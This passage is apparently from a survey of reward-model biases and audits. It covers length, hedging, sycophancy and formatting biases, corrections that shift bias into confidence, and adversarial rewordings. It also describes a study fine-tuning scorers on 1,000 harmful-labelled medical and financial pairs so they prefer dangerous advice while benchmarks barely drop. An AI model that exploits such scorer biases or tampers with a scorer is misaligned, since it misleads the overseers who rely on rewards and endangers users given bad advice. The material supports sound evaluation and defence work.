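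All five scorers had a length bias, but its direction varied. The oldest design, built on the encoder model DeBERTa, did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, but usually ranked the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer scorers penalised padding, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

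Their correction works on the hidden state h that the head reads. They average h over the padded answers, subtract the average over the short ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity, which they then remove:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

With a linear head whose weights are w, the corrected score is w · h − (p · h)(w · p). A developer can get the same score by replacing w with w − (w · p) p, so scoring takes no extra compute. The correction narrowed the gap between padded and short answers for both kinds of bias, without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2.

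ODIN instead separates length from quality during training, so that a policy can train on the quality score alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude from ODIN's poor PPO result in the SMORM experiments that treating length as the only bias is not enough, though ODIN was a rival to their own method. *BiasReducer* (2026) covers several attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each new dataset, it edits the head to reduce the influence of whichever of these the scores depend on most.

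### When a correction moves the bias

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO against a Skywork scorer, and subtracted a penalty for length:

R′ = R − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 4, an extra 200 tokens lowered a response's score by 8 points. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but they also became more confident, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

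Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Length and confidence both help predict the score, so a policy that can no longer gain from one exploits the other. A length penalty may also contribute more directly, by discouraging phrases like "I'm not certain, but" because they add tokens.

A correction can also go too far. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) used scorers to label preference pairs, then trained Gemma 2 on those pairs with DPO. With labels from a GRM scorer, the model's answers became 16% longer and contained 43% more bold text than before training. With a length penalty added to the scorer, the answers were 10% shorter than before training but still contained 23% more bold text.

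The usual tests can't show whether a correction has replaced one bias with another or overcorrected. Many corrections, including ArmoRM's adjustment for verbosity, estimate how strongly the score depends on length in a reference set and subtract that amount. This removes the dependence from the reference set by construction, but the trained policy writes different responses, where the dependence may return or another bias may replace it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed test set can distinguish a correction that worked from one that introduced another bias or overcorrected, even if the true quality of every response is known. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to distinguish these three outcomes.

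### Confidence, formatting and agreement

To test for a bias towards confident answers, Fein and colleagues added openings such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to otherwise unchanged answers. A good scorer should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one. All five scorers instead favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

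Removing the hedging direction from the hidden state helped. Each scorer then tended to favour the direct version on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version where it had been wrong. This didn't work well for sycophancy or for bias towards particular language models' writing styles. Fein and colleagues suggest that these biases depend too much on context for a single direction to capture them.

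A test for agreement should keep both responses fixed and change only the opinion in the prompt. Suppose answer A is correct and answer B is wrong. In one version of the prompt the user believes A, and in the other the user believes B. Let D be A's score minus B's score within one prompt, which cancels any offset that the prompt adds. Then

agreement effect = (D when the user believes A − D when the user believes B) / 2

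If D is 3.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, the agreement effect is 2 but the average gap in favour of the correct answer is only 1.5, so this scorer would give the higher score to whichever answer the user already believed.

Nadaf's results show that small tests can conflict. On two pairs per scorer, both ArmoRM and an older Skywork model gave sycophantic responses much lower scores. Yet when he shifted the Skywork model's hidden states in the direction associated with agreement, the score rose by about 1 point per unit of shift, more than for any of the other five concepts he tried. ArmoRM also rewarded confidence and formatting, while Skywork penalised them, on two pairs each. A bias found in one scorer may not exist in another, and measuring it takes hundreds of pairs.

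Benchmarks can hide these biases if their correct answers share the surface features that scorers favor. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for such features without running any scorer. In the Focus domain, nine of the ten most informative features concerned length or formatting rather than particular words. In Safety, responses with an apologetic refusal had 161 times higher odds of being correct than those without one. This doesn't prove that any scorer relies on these features, but one that did could still do well on the benchmark. RM-Bench's style-controlled pairs are therefore a better check.

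New training pairs can make a cue useless for predicting which response is preferred. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and identified six features that might be earning undeserved reward. It then rewrote rejected responses to include these features and fine-tuned three scorers on the resulting pairs. All three improved on two tests of bias and largely kept their general accuracy. A sample of 50 pairs can suggest what to look for, but it may miss rarer biases.

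### Rewording that changes the ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. Some alterations are realistic, such as paraphrases and typos. Others are meant to mislead the scorer, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct code and "# good" to every line of the incorrect code.

The clearest example comes from the mathematics problems in RewardBench, where the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the apparent mathematical skill was recognition of the format.

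The ten leading public models tested, seven scorers and three generative judges, were all fragile. The scorer with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations. URM, one of the ten, was fragile even though it predicts attribute scores.

To make a scorer more stable, Wu and colleagues paraphrased each training response y as ỹ and added a penalty for scoring the two differently:

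L = (r(x, y) − rating)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

With α = 10, their own scorers, trained on HelpSteer2's attribute ratings, gave these results:

| Category | Ordinary scorer: original pairs | Ordinary scorer: altered pairs | With penalty: original pairs | With penalty: altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
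| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy on altered pairs in three categories and lowered it in Safety, where the training data had few relevant examples. It also lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 2 to 6 points. Some of that loss may be harmless if the ordinary scorer was relying on cues like the box. In best-of-64 sampling and fine-tuning, a language-model judge preferred responses chosen with the more stable scorer in up to 59% of comparisons.

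### Values inherited from the backbone

In 2025, Christian, Kirk and colleagues introduced a way to find the short answers a scorer scores highest. They gave the scorer a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the response. Variants of "Love" scored highest with a scorer built on Gemma, while "Freedom" scored highest with one that the same developer built on Llama using the same preference data.

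Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, repeated the search with ten leading scorers and 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. They used a published word list that separates agency (success, ability, freedom) from communion (love, family, friendship). Llama-based scorers ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based scorers did, and Gemma-based scorers ranked communion words higher, but the pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. On average, the Gemma scorers' ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama scorers' included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

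Even before any preference training, the original Llama and Gemma models show the same difference in the probabilities they assign to these words. To see how much of it survives training, Christian and colleagues trained scorers on both backbones with identical data and settings. On Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. In tests with other amounts of data, the Llama and Gemma scorers came close together only with about 100,000 pairs or more. A scorer built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. The backbones' tendencies probably persist because pairs about recipes or code contain little information about whether freedom matters more than love.

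Scorers aren't usually used to rate one-word answers, and the experiments don't measure how much these differences affect the ranking of full responses. The question also has no correct answer, so neither tendency is an error. But a developer who picks a backbone for its accuracy also gets its values, usually without checking them. Comparing scorers built on different backbones would reveal the difference, and preference pairs that deal directly with such choices might reduce it.

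### Harmful preferences that spread from one domain

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (October 2026) show how little data it takes to change a finished scorer. They fine-tuned two Skywork-Reward-V2 scorers, built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, and labelled the harmful response as chosen in every pair. One prompt comes from the parent of a two-year-old who has just had a first seizure with a fever. The sound response says that a doctor must see the child today, and the harmful one says there is usually no need to hurry.

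The two responses in each pair were similar in length and in how much they hedged. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the 799 test pairs, so a scorer couldn't succeed by learning one model's style. The test covered eight domains, including law, home safety and relationships. Before fine-tuning, neither scorer ever gave the harmful response the higher score. Puri and Prakash also trained language models with the same backbones on the same pairs. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful response afterwards:

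| Backbone and training domain | Language model, untrained | Language model, supervised | Language model, DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

(For the Llama reward model trained on financial pairs, the paper also gives 95.5% in one place.) The preference for harmful responses spread to every domain, but unevenly. After training on medical data, the Llama scorer favoured the harmful response in 100% of pairs about home safety but only 55% of pairs about relationships.

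The table's comparison with language models may understate how much DPO changed them. For the language models, Puri and Prakash measured which response had the higher probability per token. DPO trains the implicit reward instead, so a DPO model can learn the harmful preference while still giving the sound response a higher probability.

As a control, they fine-tuned the same scorers on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one was labelled chosen. The Llama scorer then favoured harmful advice in 9.5% of test pairs. This is evidence that harmful labels, not fine-tuning in general, reversed the ranking. The control isn't perfectly matched, because the polite responses were 29% longer and often less specific. When they retrained all of the scorer's weights instead of a small set of added weights, the control's rate rose to 19.4%.

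Both kinds of fine-tuning also brought the scores closer together. A score is approximately the length of the hidden state, about 145 for the Llama scorer, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the head's weights. Before fine-tuning, the average angle was 77.9° for sound responses and 92.8° for harmful ones, which gives scores of about 30 and −7. After medical training, both angles were close to 90°, but the angle for harmful responses was about 1° smaller, so they scored 2.6 points higher. The polite control brought the angles almost as close together without reversing their order. Even harmless fine-tuning on a narrow topic can therefore make a scorer give responses nearly equal scores, which slows reinforcement learning.

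Someone checking only the benchmark average would probably not have noticed a problem. The Llama scorer's RewardBench 2 score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical training and to 79.0 after financial training, both still above the unmodified Qwen scorer's 77.9. Its Safety score fell further, from 96.3 to 85.3 after medical training, but remained high.

The effect was weaker outside requests for advice. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the Llama scorer favoured harmful responses in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. Both scorers come from one developer, most results come from a single run, and Puri and Prakash didn't train a policy against the altered scorers. Because all 1,000 training pairs had harmful labels, the study applies best to a scorer that somebody has tampered with or fine-tuned carelessly. It doesn't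 show what a few bad labels in a large dataset would do.

### Auditing a scorer before use

An audit should examine the exact version of the scorer that will be used, because a short fine-tune can change it this much. The developer should set the failure thresholds before seeing the results.

**Matched pairs.** Each pair should differ in one feature, such as length, hedging, formatting or agreement with the user. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides prompts for making them. With one prompt, a language model makes a response vaguer. With another, it makes the vague version specific again at about the same length. Both versions then come from the language model, so its style is less likely to explain a difference in score. The set should also include sound and harmful advice from several domains, because Puri and Prakash's scorers failed on such advice. About 400 pairs per feature should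 be enough.

**Length within each prompt.** Pooling responses to different prompts can give a misleading correlation between length and score. Suppose two responses to a recipe prompt have 100 and 200 words and score 5 and 4, while two responses to a tax prompt have 500 and 600 words and score 9 and 8. The pooled correlation is 0.88, but the shorter response to each prompt scores higher. A developer can avoid this problem by calculating the correlation separately for each prompt, using perhaps 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, and averaging the results. A positive average isn't necessarily a bias, because people may also prefer the longer responses. Human ratings of some of the same responses would show whether they do.

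To test whether a reward model is sensitive to wording, a developer can paraphrase both responses in a pair and check whether their ranking changes. If rewording a response moves its score by as much as the typical gap between the two best candidates, best-of-n sampling is partly choosing between wordings. People should check a sample of the reversed rankings, in case the paraphrase changed the meaning.

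If a scorer has separate heads for attributes such as correctness and verbosity, adding a deliberate factual error to a response should lower its correctness score and leave its verbosity score almost unchanged. Nadaf's experiments showed that looking at which parts of the network contribute most to a score can't replace such a test. On one pair of responses, a component of the Skywork scorer contributed 5.6 points to the score gap, yet replacing its output had almost no effect.

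People should compare the highest-scoring response from best-of-n sampling with a randomly chosen response to the same prompt, without knowing which is which. This check comes closest to showing what optimisation will favour. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. Specialists should review medical, legal and financial answers, because harmful advice can sound competent. If reviewers find no serious harm in 300 top-scoring responses, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1%.

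The limits below are rules of thumb, and a scorer for high-risk uses needs stricter ones.

| Check | Stop deployment if | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | A change of form lowers accuracy on correct answers by more than 10 points, the user's opinion usually decides the ranking, or harmful advice outscores sound advice in more than 1% of pairs | Biases that nobody thought to test, and which of the remaining ones a policy will exploit |
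| Length within each prompt | The average correlation with length is more than 0.2 above that of human ratings | Opposite biases on different kinds of prompt that cancel out, and the effect of responses longer than any in the sample |
| Paraphrases | Accuracy falls by more than 5 points, or rewording moves scores as much as the typical gap between the top two responses | Mistakes that the scorer makes in every wording |
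| Attribute scores | A score used in a gate, threshold or limit doesn't respond to its own attribute, or responds more strongly to another | Flaws in the features that all the heads share |
| Highest-scoring responses | People don't clearly prefer them to random responses, or they include serious harm | Rare failures, mistakes that the reviewers share, and responses that only a later policy would write |
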